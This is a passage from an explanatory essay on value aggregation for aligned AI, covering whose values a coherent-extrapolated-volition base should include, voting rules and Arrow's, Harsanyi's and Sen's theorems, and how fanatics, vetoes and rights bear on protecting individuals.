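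The causes of bad values matter, as well as how many people hold them. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries most about malevolent traits, such as sadism and narcissism, and about fanatical ideologies. More knowledge might change a fanatic whose cruelty depends on a false belief, but it is less likely to change a sadist, who may already have the facts right.

The guesses still help in choosing a base, because a group protects against bad members only if they are a minority. Suppose designers choose the base at random and the majority decides. The table shows the chance that most of the base would value suffering, for three possible shares of such people in the population.

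| Share in the population | One person | 11 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0006% | almost zero |
| 30% | 30% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even a small lottery is far safer than a single ruler if the share is 5% or 30%, but no group is large enough to help if it is 50%. The figures depend on random choice, so they do not apply to a group of friends or a team of developers with similar views. The reply post favours a group for a different reason. The good members might ask for good lives for everyone, and selfish members might not object as long as nobody bothered them.

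### How much people would still disagree

If everyone's values converged on reflection, it would not matter whose values designers counted, and they could choose the people whose values were easiest to measure. The more people would still disagree after reflection, the more the outcome depends on whose values are counted. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, thinks that interests conflict at every level above the individual. His example is a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and cannot please them all. He expects an AI serving humanity in general to have the same problem on a far larger scale.

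A commenter replied that the world could improve in ways that would please almost everyone, for example by saving people dying of cancer. Miller doubted even this, because billions of people regard death as natural and necessary and might see an AI that extended life as evil. But he also cited research suggesting that people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault and assault as worse than theft. Miller's evidence of conflict concerns what people want now. It makes disagreement after reflection more plausible, but a good extrapolation would remove some of the conflict, and nobody knows how much. A participant in the discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* had seen no convincing argument that extrapolated values are unique, stable or shared by everyone.

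The economist Robin Hanson thinks people overestimate what humans have in common. He argues in *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* that culture shapes our values far more than DNA, and cites the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be. Hanson has also accused people who worry about AI of treating AIs as outsiders and wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of this accusation implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. If we should fear a powerful AI because its values differ slightly from ours, we may have to fear other people for the same reason.

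A base whose values differ slightly from ours may do little harm if it only gives different weights to the things we value, but it can ruin the future for us if it leaves one of them out completely. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between happiness (h) and freedom (f), and Carla rates the result as √(h × f). Her ideal is an even split, which scores 50. If Dev is in charge and cares a little more about happiness, so that he maximises h^0.6 × f^0.4, he chooses 60 units of happiness and 40 of freedom, and Carla's score is √2,400, or about 49. But if Dev cares only about happiness, he spends all 100 units on it, and Carla's score is zero. A varied base is less likely than a uniform one to leave out something we value.

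### Animals, future people and digital minds

Standard CEV counts animals' interests only as far as humans would care about them on reflection. No living human experiences the world as a pig does, so extrapolating only from humans could leave out something that matters to pigs. An alternative called Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition would include every being with a reasonable chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Its defenders compare standard CEV to a version that extrapolates only men's wishes. Women would have good reason not to rely on men caring about them as much as about themselves, even though men might turn out to do so.

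They think excluding animals and digital minds could do even more harm. Humans already cause immense suffering on farms for little benefit. A powerful civilisation might also spread wildlife to other planets or run detailed simulations full of suffering minds, and copying a digital mind may take few resources. In the discussion of *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, one participant suggests that humanity's CEV might do net harm if it made a universe of paperclips less likely, because that universe might contain far less suffering.

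Yudkowsky's side can reply that if animals ought to count, wiser humans would presumably see this and have the AI protect them. It can also reply that including animals would do nothing to keep the peace, because they neither help build the AI nor threaten to fight over it. The second argument is weak because it applies equally to the subsistence farmer. The first is better, but it depends on future humans being kind, and Yudkowsky himself was unsure that they would be.

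Including animals creates further problems. Nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it knew more and thought better, or whether those wishes would still be the squirrel's own. Insects greatly outnumber people, so giving every possibly sentient being equal weight could leave humans with almost no influence. A designer could give some beings less weight, but would then have to justify the weights. A fixed rule against cruelty could protect animals from much suffering without giving them a vote.

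Future people and digital minds raise a further difficulty, because the AI's own actions affect which of them will exist. An AI that tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could create 80 billion digital minds that want only to see the number seven on a screen, and they would outnumber the 8 billion or so living humans by about ten to one. Under the sentientist proposal, the AI avoids this by acting only on the wishes of beings that exist at the time, and new beings join the base once they exist. The current base would then decide whom to create, knowing that newcomers will share their influence.

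This blocks the AI's shortcut, but existing members can still create allies. A faction could press for the creation of millions of digital minds that share its views, and the proposal relies on the other members to refuse. It also gives people who will live in 2200 no influence over decisions made before their birth, some of which may be irreversible.

### Who chooses the base

Someone has to choose the base, the group whose values are counted, before its members can make any choices. The procedure that replaces CEV could have a different base, but only members of the first base would have a say in the change. If a base of humans decided to leave out animals, the animals would have no vote on the decision.

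One possible test of a base is whether its members would, on reflection, choose it again. But several bases can pass. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla decide by majority. Ana wants only her own wishes to count, while Ben and Carla want all three of them to count. If the designers start with Ana alone, she chooses herself. If they start with all three, the majority keeps all three. Both bases pass, so the test does not show which is right, and the outcome depends on which base the designers start with.

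Developers could ask the public before they start. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira talks to Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and accuses Yudkowsky of having planned for a small team to take over the world's future without asking anyone. Shapira thinks CEV already contains enough consent, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the project advanced. But predicting that people would agree does not give them a chance to refuse. A worldwide vote would, though its organisers would first have to decide who could vote.

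## Rules for combining preferences and their limits

Once designers have decided whose values count, they need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective result. Suppose 100 people share an AI assistant and must decide how it responds when asked whether assisted dying should be legal. It could argue for legalisation (A), set out both sides (B) or decline to answer (C). Fifty-five people support legalisation and rank the policies A, B, C. The other 45 oppose it and rank them B, C, A. Everyone has thought the matter through and will not change their mind, so the result depends only on the rule.

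### One set of ballots, two winners

Under majority comparison, we take the policies two at a time and count how many people prefer each. A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. The case for this rule is strong when there are only two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only one that can handle every combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike and let a single changed vote break a tie.

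The Borda count scores an option by how many rivals each voter ranks below it. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. B gets 55 points from the supporters and 90 from the opponents, while A gets 110 from the supporters and none from the opponents. B wins by 145 to 110, with C on 45. The results differ because majority comparison ignores how low the losing side ranks the winner, and the opponents rank A last. The difference also matters outside elections, because RLHF tends to order answers in much the same way as the Borda count.

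When there are more than two options, the winner can depend on the voting method. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three well-known methods produce three different winners. The methods are the Borda count; instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again; and ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when majorities conflict. A developer who promises that an AI will do what people prefer therefore still has to choose a method, and that choice can change what the AI does.

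### What the ballots leave out

A ranking records the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. The table gives two sets of utilities that both fit the ballots. For now, assume that everyone's utilities are on the same scale.

| | A: argue for | B: both sides | C: decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: each supporter | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 1: each opponent | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Case 1: total for all 100 | **73** | 28 | 20.25 |
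| Case 2: each supporter | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Case 2: each opponent | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Case 2: total for all 100 | 33 | **72.5** | 26.5 |

In case 1, the supporters badly want an assistant that argues their side and the opponents hardly mind, so A has the highest total. In case 2, the opponents care a great deal and the supporters hardly at all, so B has the highest total. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only ballots can find the highest total in both, however many ballots are collected. Halpern and colleagues note that even with two answers to compare, choices alone aren't enough to tell which has the higher total, unless people's chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with how much more they like it.

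To get the highest total utility from a vote between two options, we would have to weight each vote by the voter's stake, the difference in utility between the options for that person. Between A and B, a supporter's stake is 0.9 and an opponent's is 0.1 in case 1. In case 2, a supporter's stake is 0.1 and an opponent's is 1.

Ballots also don't show who is badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example in which Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and the proposal is to move some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it, but they would vote the same way if Paul were the rich one, because each wants more for himself. A rule based only on how people rank the options therefore has to treat taking from the rich and taking from the poor alike.

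### Majorities that go round in a circle

Majority comparison at least produced a winner with 100 people, but it may not with three. Ewa, who wants wide access to assisted dying, ranks the policies A, B, C. Carla, who opposes it, ranks them B, C, A. Dev thinks an assistant should stay out of politics but should take a position if it speaks at all, so he ranks them C, A, B.

Ewa and Dev prefer policy A to B, Ewa and Carla prefer B to C, and Carla and Dev prefer C to A. Whichever policy they adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. The Borda count gives each policy 3 points, so it doesn't produce a winner either. If they vote on two policies at a time, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. A chair who wants C puts A against B first and then puts C against the winner, while a chair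 who wants A starts with B against C.

If every combination of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be common in large electorates. But real preferences usually have some structure, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. When Carla, Dev and Ewa were choosing a time limit for assisted dying, each had a favourite and liked other limits less the further they were from it, which makes their preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority comparison never cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins. Here that is Dev's limit of 3 months. But Dev's ranking of the assistant's policies is not single-peaked, because B is a compromise between A and C and he likes it least.

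### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority comparison. He considered rules that take several people's rankings of three or more options and produce one collective ranking, and he set five conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Ordering:** the result ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
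- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, it ranks higher in the result.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions, so anyone who wants a rule has to give up one condition or collect more information than rankings.

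Restricting the rule to single-peaked preferences gives up universal domain. Discussion may help make preferences single-peaked, and experiments with deliberative polls are consistent with this. But the designer has to know beforehand that the preferences will be single-peaked, and Dev's ranking, though reasonable, was enough to cause a cycle.

Without the ordering requirement, the result can have gaps. All 100 people prefer B to C, so a rule based on unanimity can rank B above C and leave A unranked. CEV also leaves disputed questions open, though it requires less than unanimity. A designer could instead keep the result complete but let ties be inconsistent, so that A ties with B and B ties with C while A beats C. Allan Gibbard proved that, under Arrow's other conditions, this always creates an oligarchy, a group whose members can decide everything together and each have a veto. The rule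 could also produce a lottery instead of a ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe one kind of lottery that would give each policy a one-in-three chance in the three-person cycle but would always select A for the 100 people.

Weak Pareto is the hardest condition to give up, because doing so means overruling everyone at once. But overruling everyone is sometimes justified. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is mistaken, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. Extrapolating their preferences would help here, since both might refuse if they were better informed.

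The Borda count violates independence. Suppose the 45 opponents come to dislike evasive assistants and now rank the policies B, A, C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A's score rises to 155 while B's stays at 145, so A wins. This also gives people a reason to lie. If B, A, C were the opponents' honest ranking, they could make B win by pretending to like A least. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

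Even so, Conitzer and colleagues think independence is the condition to weaken to avoid dictators, oligarchs and people with vetoes. The political scientist Gerry Mackie gives a reason to doubt that the condition was ever reasonable. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would have forbidden using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide between George W. Bush and Al Gore, though Nader was on the ballot. How people rank a third candidate can be an imperfect clue to how strongly they feel about the other two, and majority comparison does not use it.

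Dropping the non-dictatorship condition is the simplest solution technically. An AI that follows one ruler's ranking never faces a cycle, and other people's wishes matter only where the ruler is indifferent.

Arrow's conditions apply to rules that start from rankings, so another way to avoid his impossibility result is to collect more information than rankings contain. People could grade each policy from "excellent" to "terrible", and the policy with the highest median grade would win. With an odd number of voters, this rule meets all five conditions once we restate them for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover this possibility. But people have to mean roughly the same thing by "good", and if their standards differ too much, a similar impossibility result applies. Utilities raise the same difficulty. The economist Amartya Sen proved that they avoid the impossibility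 only if we can compare one person's with another's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by considering gambles as well as certain outcomes. His aggregation theorem has three premises. Each person's ranking of gambles must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that it follows expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes. The overall ranking, from better to worse for the group, must satisfy the same conditions. And the overall ranking must respect unanimity: if a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall value of an outcome can be written as

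W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the people's utilities and w₁ to wₙ are positive weights.

If two gambles give everyone the same expected utility, they are equally good overall by the unanimity premise, so overall value depends only on the list of individual utilities. The value of a fifty-fifty gamble is the average of the values of its two outcomes, both for each person and for the group. The formula that turns individual utilities into overall value must therefore turn the average of two lists of utilities into the average of their overall values. Only a weighted sum does this, with or without an added constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.

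The theorem does not supply the weights. If we multiply Carla's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, W stays the same, so her weight means nothing until we fix her scale. Even then, many sets of weights satisfy Harsanyi's premises, and they can favor different options. In case 1, we can stretch each opponent's utilities to run from 0 for A to 1 for B. If everyone has a weight of 1, A wins by 55 to 50.5. If we raise each opponent's weight to 1.2, B wins by 59.5 to 55.

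Some critics reject a premise, as Peter Diamond did in 1967 when he objected to the one that the overall ranking follows expected utility theory. Suppose two patients are equally ill and there is one dose of a drug. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than just giving the dose to one of them. But if the two outcomes are equally good overall, expected utility theory implies that the coin toss is exactly as good as either.

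Sen accepted the mathematics for the sake of argument but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities come from preferences between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being, as it might be if she dislikes risk. One policy leaves two people with well-being of 81 and 1, and another leaves both with 36. The unequal policy has more total well-being, 82 against 72, but the equal policy has more total utility, 12 against 10. An overall ranking could therefore satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and still differ from a utilitarian's ranking. John Weymark formalized the objection, and in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) he traces it to the claim that these utilities establish only an order, whereas Harsanyi needs the distances between them to be meaningful.

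Harsanyi insisted that his argument needed only rationality and respect for unanimity, as Mongin (1994) recounts. He accused Sen of a "cumbersome camouflage operation" for using these utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had a good reason to. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not determine whether one improvement in a person's life was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi's scale therefore had no definite older scale to contradict, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. She accepts, however, that his theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can have a utilitarian meaning.

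Greaves is more convincing about the terminology, but the choice of scale still matters in practice. A designer who uses utilities based on people's preferences between gambles lets their attitudes to risk affect the outcome, perhaps without intending to.

### Putting people on one scale

To add utilities, we have to decide how large a gain to one person makes up for another's loss. Arrow thought such interpersonal comparisons had no meaning. We make them constantly in daily life, for example when we give up a seat to someone on crutches, but only roughly and without numbers.

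A common shortcut is to rescale each person's utilities so that their best option is 1 and their worst is 0. In case 1, the supporters' utilities already have this range. The opponents' utilities run only from 0.4 to 0.5, so rescaling stretches their differences tenfold and narrows A's win over B from 73–28 to 55–50.5. If each supporter had rated B at 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would have won 73–33.5 before rescaling but lost 55–56 after it.

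Rescaling favours people who care little about a choice over people with a great deal at stake, because a dying patient gets the same range as someone with a passing opinion. But it does treat people equally in one clear sense, and it stops anyone from gaining influence by claiming enormous utilities. People can still exaggerate within the range. If A's supporters all report 0 for B, A wins by 55 to 45 whatever they really feel. Some rules, such as taking the median, resist this. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 while two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

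After rescaling, A always scores 55, and B scores 45 plus 55 times the utility that A's supporters assign to B. B therefore wins if that utility is above 2/11, or about 0.18, which means that A's supporters would rather have B for certain than an 18% chance of A and an 82% chance of C. Greater caution about risk among A's supporters could change the winner from A to B, even if they felt the same about the policies. The Borda count sets this utility at 0.5 for everyone. Its totals of 145 for B and 110 for A, when halved, equal the rescaled totals of 72.5 and 55 in case 2.

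Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options are available, so whoever lists the options can change the outcome by adding one that nobody wants. For example, case 1 could also include a policy D, under which the assistant reports anyone who asks about assisted dying to the police. Supporters put D as far below C as C is below A, and opponents find it as bad as A. On the supporters' new scale, D is 0, C is 0.5 and B is 0.55. A still scores 55, but B rises from 50.5 to 75.25 and wins.

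A designer who has only the ballots can still limit the possible loss. Halpern and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the highest possible ratio of the best available total to the chosen option's total. On rescaled utilities, choosing A has a distortion of about 1.8, because A's total is 55 while B's could be almost 100. Choosing B has a distortion of about 1.2, because B's total could be as low as 45 while A's is 55. This is a good reason to choose B, but only if we accept the rescaling.

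### The sum, the product and the worst-off person

Even with a common scale, we may not want to add. Two other ways to combine utilities are Nash welfare, which multiplies them, and the worst-off criterion, which looks only at the lowest. Suppose Ewa and Carla are choosing among three new policies and have these utilities:

| Policy | Ewa | Carla | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
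| X | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The sum does not depend on how the benefits are divided between the two women, so a large enough gain for Ewa can outweigh Carla's poor result under X. Nash welfare gives more weight to gains for someone who has little, so it ranks Y first. The worst-off criterion selects Z, and would still do so if Ewa's utility under Y were a million.

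Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about this choice, although both imagined someone choosing without knowing who they would turn out to be. If the chooser has an even chance of being Ewa or Carla, expected utility is 5 under X, 4.5 under Y and 4 under Z, so Harsanyi would choose X. Rawls thought the chooser should guard against the worst position, which means choosing Z. The choice between the two approaches depends on how much risk it is reasonable to take with someone else's life.

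The three methods also require different comparisons between people. If we multiply all of Carla's utilities by ten, the best policy by sum changes from X to Z, and the best by the worst-off criterion changes from Z to X. Y still has the highest product, because all three products are ten times larger. Nash welfare, which uses the product, is therefore attractive when nobody knows how to compare different people's units. But it needs a meaningful zero. If we instead add 10 to each of Carla's original utilities, the products for X, Y and Z become 99, 78 and 56, so the best policy changes from Y to X.

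The scale from 0 to 1 gives each person's least favourite option a zero. For the original 100 people, A and C therefore both have a product of zero, because the opponents rank A last and the supporters rank C last. B wins by the product and by the worst-off criterion, and it would still win with 99 supporters and one opponent. A rule meant to protect the worst-off person can therefore give one person a veto over something that matters very little to them.

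### An AI with many users

Arrow's theorem concerns a single collective ranking, which an assistant that answers users privately may not need, so the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that serves many people. Such an assistant could argue for legalisation with users who want that and set out both sides for everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who disagree about dinner and go to different restaurants. They also warn that separate AI systems could divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict. Some decisions also have a single outcome for everyone, such as whether an AI that manages a hospital's budget keeps the hospice open.

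Extrapolation does not remove the problem either, because the theorem applies to rankings from any source, including an AI's predictions of what people would want on reflection. Majority comparison would work well if reflection made preferences single-peaked, even if people still disagreed. A very capable AI might learn much more than a ballot reveals about how strongly people feel, perhaps including that Carla's utility under Y really is 3. But it would still need a moral standard to decide whether Y is better than Z, which more facts about Carla would not provide.

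Harsanyi's theorem implies that an AI that maximises expected utility and never goes against what is better for everyone acts as if it had given each person a weight. Its developers may never have written any weights down, but outsiders with a common scale for people's utilities could in principle estimate them from the AI's choices. Developers can avoid this result only by rejecting one of the theorem's premises, for example by letting the AI toss a coin for fairness or having it protect a right that everyone would be willing to trade away. If they keep the premises, the people affected can reasonably ask what their weight is and who chose it.

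## What protects one person from the group

Giving everyone equal weight does not stop a group from sacrificing one member. Ewa and Carla counted equally in the sum of their utilities, but the sum was still higher under the policy that left Carla badly off. If more people gained as Ewa did, their gains could outweigh an even larger loss to Carla.

### One life and many

A patient who accepts a painful operation now to be healthy next year makes a sensible trade. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons," he wrote. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argued that no social entity bears a loss for its own greater good, because "there are only individual people, different individual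 people, with their own individual lives."

Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons. As an argument against simply adding up utilities, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A larger gain makes up for a loss only if the same person gets both.
2. When Carla loses and Ewa gains, nobody gets both.
3. A rule that looks only at the total treats Ewa's gain as if it made up for Carla's loss.
4. So the total alone cannot justify Carla's loss to her.

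Rawls concluded that society should secure basic liberties for everyone before it pursues other advantages. Nozick concluded that rights are "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, no matter how much good violating them would do.

A utilitarian can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. If Carla has to wait an hour so that an ambulance can save Ewa's life, nothing makes up for Carla's hour, but most people think the delay is justified. Once we allow that, we still have to decide which losses are too large to impose on someone, and we can't do so by appealing to the separateness of persons.

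In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questioned how deep the separation between people goes. He argued that a person's life holds together only through physical continuity and links such as memory, intention and character, which can weaken over time. Carla at 80 may have little in common with Carla at 10. If the unity of one life is less deep than we assumed, the boundary between two lives may matter less too. Parfit saw that this could also help the other side, since perhaps even a gain to the old woman does not make up for a loss to the child, but he thought it reasonable to give less weight to fairness between lives. This is a weak reply on Carla's behalf, because she has at least some of these links to her later self and none to Ewa, though linked minds would complicate the matter.

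### Two readers and one book

Sen proved in 1970 that giving each person even a minimal protected area of life can conflict with unanimity. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because the thought amuses him, but he would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

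Each man now gets the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude prefers that nobody read it, so nobody reading it beats the prude reading it. The lewd man wants to read it, so the lewd man reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by unanimity the prude reading it beats the lewd man reading it. Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to another.

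Sen's theorem covers any rule that must work for every combination of preferences. If such a rule respects unanimity and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each, it will sometimes produce a cycle like this. Respect for unanimity is also a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, so an AI that maximises a weighted sum cannot guarantee both men even this much privacy.

The usual liberal answer is to let each man decide about his own reading. The lewd man then reads the book, although both men would have preferred that the prude read it. Their agreement seems less worthy of respect than one between two people about their own lives, because each man's ranking depends on what he wants the other to read, and they want it for opposite reasons.

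### The fanatics and the lottery

Preferences about other people's lives become much more dangerous when one AI acts for billions of people. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg examines a design in which each extrapolated person has a delegate who bargains and votes on what the AI should do. The delegates must act as if a lottery would pick one vote to decide everything, although no lottery takes place. This rule protects minorities, because without it a solid majority of 51% could do anything it liked to everyone else.

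Arbital presents the parliamentary approach as good for people with strong convictions. A small group that cared intensely about animals could use its limited influence to protect them. Since few other people would gain much from hurting animals in a rich future, the small group should win.

In Cederborg's thought experiment, the small group with strong convictions consists of fanatics who sincerely want heretics to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment imaginable unless the heretics' delegates join them in voting for a lesser one. The heretics' delegates have to treat the lottery as real, so they agree. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

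Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023, using simpler numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create a Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Give Heaven a value of 1 and an empty future a value of 0. If all the others would choose Heaven for everyone, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. She would rather let the fanatics use all the world's resources as they please, provided they leave her alone. Her delegate will accept any certain outcome that is better for her than the lottery. The table gives the lottery's value to her for other numbers.

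| How bad Hell is, compared with how good Heaven is | 1% are fanatics | 0.01% are fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 100 times | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 times | −9.01 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 times | −999.01 | −9.00 |

One reply to Cederborg holds that true fanatics are too rare to matter. The table supports this only if there is a limit to how bad Hell can be, because a hundredfold drop in the number of fanatics makes no difference if Hell becomes a hundred times worse. The reply also suggests that engineered minds might feel joy as strongly as suffering, which would help more, since the fanatics could then extract almost nothing. Its author also guesses that nobody would remain a fanatic after reflection. A commenter on a later post is less optimistic, citing research in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going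 to hell with them. But agreeing on a questionnaire has no consequences, and those respondents had not gone through anything like extrapolation.

### What Steve cannot control

Cederborg thinks the lottery is one example of a flaw in every AI built to do what a group wants. If such an AI takes its goals from billions of people, some of those goals will concern a particular man, Steve. He has no more influence over those goals than over any others, so billions of other people decide whether the AI helps or hurts him. Cederborg's follow-up post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), compares this with an AI that serves a man named Gregg. If Gregg wants to leave his body and live on a computer, the AI may destroy every cell he has while working as intended. Similarly, what a group wants need not be good for its members, which is close to a point Nozick had made about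 social entities.

The follow-up also shows that different rules can favour different kinds of people. An AI that always follows a majority would torment 49% of people if the other 51% mildly preferred it. Another AI rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how much each person's utilities differ across the options, and adds them up. Bob gives the top score to one option and the bottom score to all the rest. With N options, rescaling puts a gap of about √N between his favourite and the others. An ordinary person who finds half the options good and half bad has a gap of only 2. Bob can therefore outvote 8 billion such people once N passes about 2.6 × 10²⁰, and an AI that can rearrange the world has far more options than that. If the AI instead uses the scale from 0 to 1, Bob counts for no more than anyone else.

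These cases show that Steve has no guarantee, but they don't support Cederborg's further conclusion that any such AI would probably be extremely bad for individuals. If most people wish Steve well and the rule limits what a few enemies can do, the AI will probably treat him well. Nobody noticed the problem with the lottery for years, and the possible harms are very large, so the argument is stronger as a reason to give Steve a protection that doesn't depend on designers finding every such mistake.

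### A veto for everyone

The most direct protection is to let each person block any plan that makes them worse off. A commenter known as Davidad suggested limiting the delegates to Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off, compared with a world without superintelligent AI. This would stop the fanatics from threatening the heretics with Hell.

Fanatics could still demand a large share of resources in return for letting others live well. In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a commenter imagines a fanatic who likes cake but resents every slice a heretic gets. If there are ten heretics, giving him eleven slices and each of them one leaves everybody better off, since the fanatic gains 11 − 10 = 1. He needs at least one slice more than all the heretics together, so he takes over half the cake however many of them there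 are. With two such fanatics, the heretics keep less than a third.

A member who refuses every bribe can stop the AI from acting at all. Suppose Bob would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished, while Dave, a heretic, objects to any punishment. No plan satisfies both, however intelligent the AI is. The commenter proposed comparing plans with what would happen if the AI did nothing. Cederborg answered that someone else might accept an AI that never acts but object to one that acts without punishing heretics, and would veto every plan except doing nothing.

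Vetoes can do harm even when the members using them aren't cruel. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who disagree about a pile of stones that came from an old temple and later became part of a newer one. One man thinks an acceptable AI must rebuild the old temple, and the other thinks it must rebuild the newer one. Each demand is harmless and easy to meet on its own, but the same stones can't rebuild both temples, so the two demands together rule out every AI. The deadlock would harm people who needed the AI's help, such as a patient waiting for a cure.

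Arbital describes a narrower veto for the case in which most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The extrapolated volition of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, could approve or reject humanity's result but not edit it. After a rejection, the AI would repeat humanity's extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. This veto makes deadlock less likely, but it protects Steve only if the contributors care about him.

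### Rights that no vote can remove

A fixed right holds regardless of anyone's vote or veto. If the AI may never torture anyone, the fanatics' delegates cannot use torture as a threat, whether they represent 1% of people or 90%. The right also protects someone who would be too frightened or confused to use a veto.

Designers have to be careful about what a right controls. Allan Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that two neighbours choosing their own bedroom colours can create a cycle if one wants the rooms to match and the other wants them to differ, because whatever the colours are, one neighbour would rather repaint. Designers therefore cannot give both neighbours a right to the combination they prefer, but they can give each a right to paint their own walls, though one of them will be disappointed.

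Cederborg proposes that each person have a right to influence which preferences about them the AI takes into account. For example, the AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expressed concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. Cederborg considers some influence of this kind necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

The exception for concern is a weak point. Sen's prude wants to keep the book from the lewd man for that man's own good, so the AI would count the prude's wish but ignore the lewd man's wish to see the prude squirm. A fanatic who believes that pain will save Steve's soul might also qualify, because he sees himself as concerned for Steve's well-being. Dropping the exception would close this gap, but then nobody's wish to rescue Steve from a mistake would count unless Steve approved.

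In the same discussion, someone suggested removing the delegates' hostile wishes instead. Cederborg replied with the example of George, who just thinks it would be nice if heretics received a certain treatment. George may feel no hatred, and the treatment may still be terrible for the heretics. Checking whom a wish is about catches this case even when there is no malice to detect.

Rights have drawbacks even when they work. Sen's two readers end up with an outcome that both like less than another. A right may also be hard to define. A right to decide about one's own death supports a patient who wants a doctor's help to die, but frail people may claim protection from pressure to ask for that help. A demanding member can try to stretch his rights, as the prude would if he claimed a right to live in a street where nobody owned the book. A cruel member can look for victims whom the list of rights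 leaves out.

### A separate share for each person

Rights against harm do not settle how resources are divided. Another approach is to divide the resources and let each person decide how to use their share. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses, because each can then get at least half by their own estimate. In the 1940s, mathematicians extended this to any number of people, so that each of n people gets at least 1/n by their own estimate. Nobody has to compare Carla's happiness with Ewa's, and a majority cannot vote to take away someone's piece.

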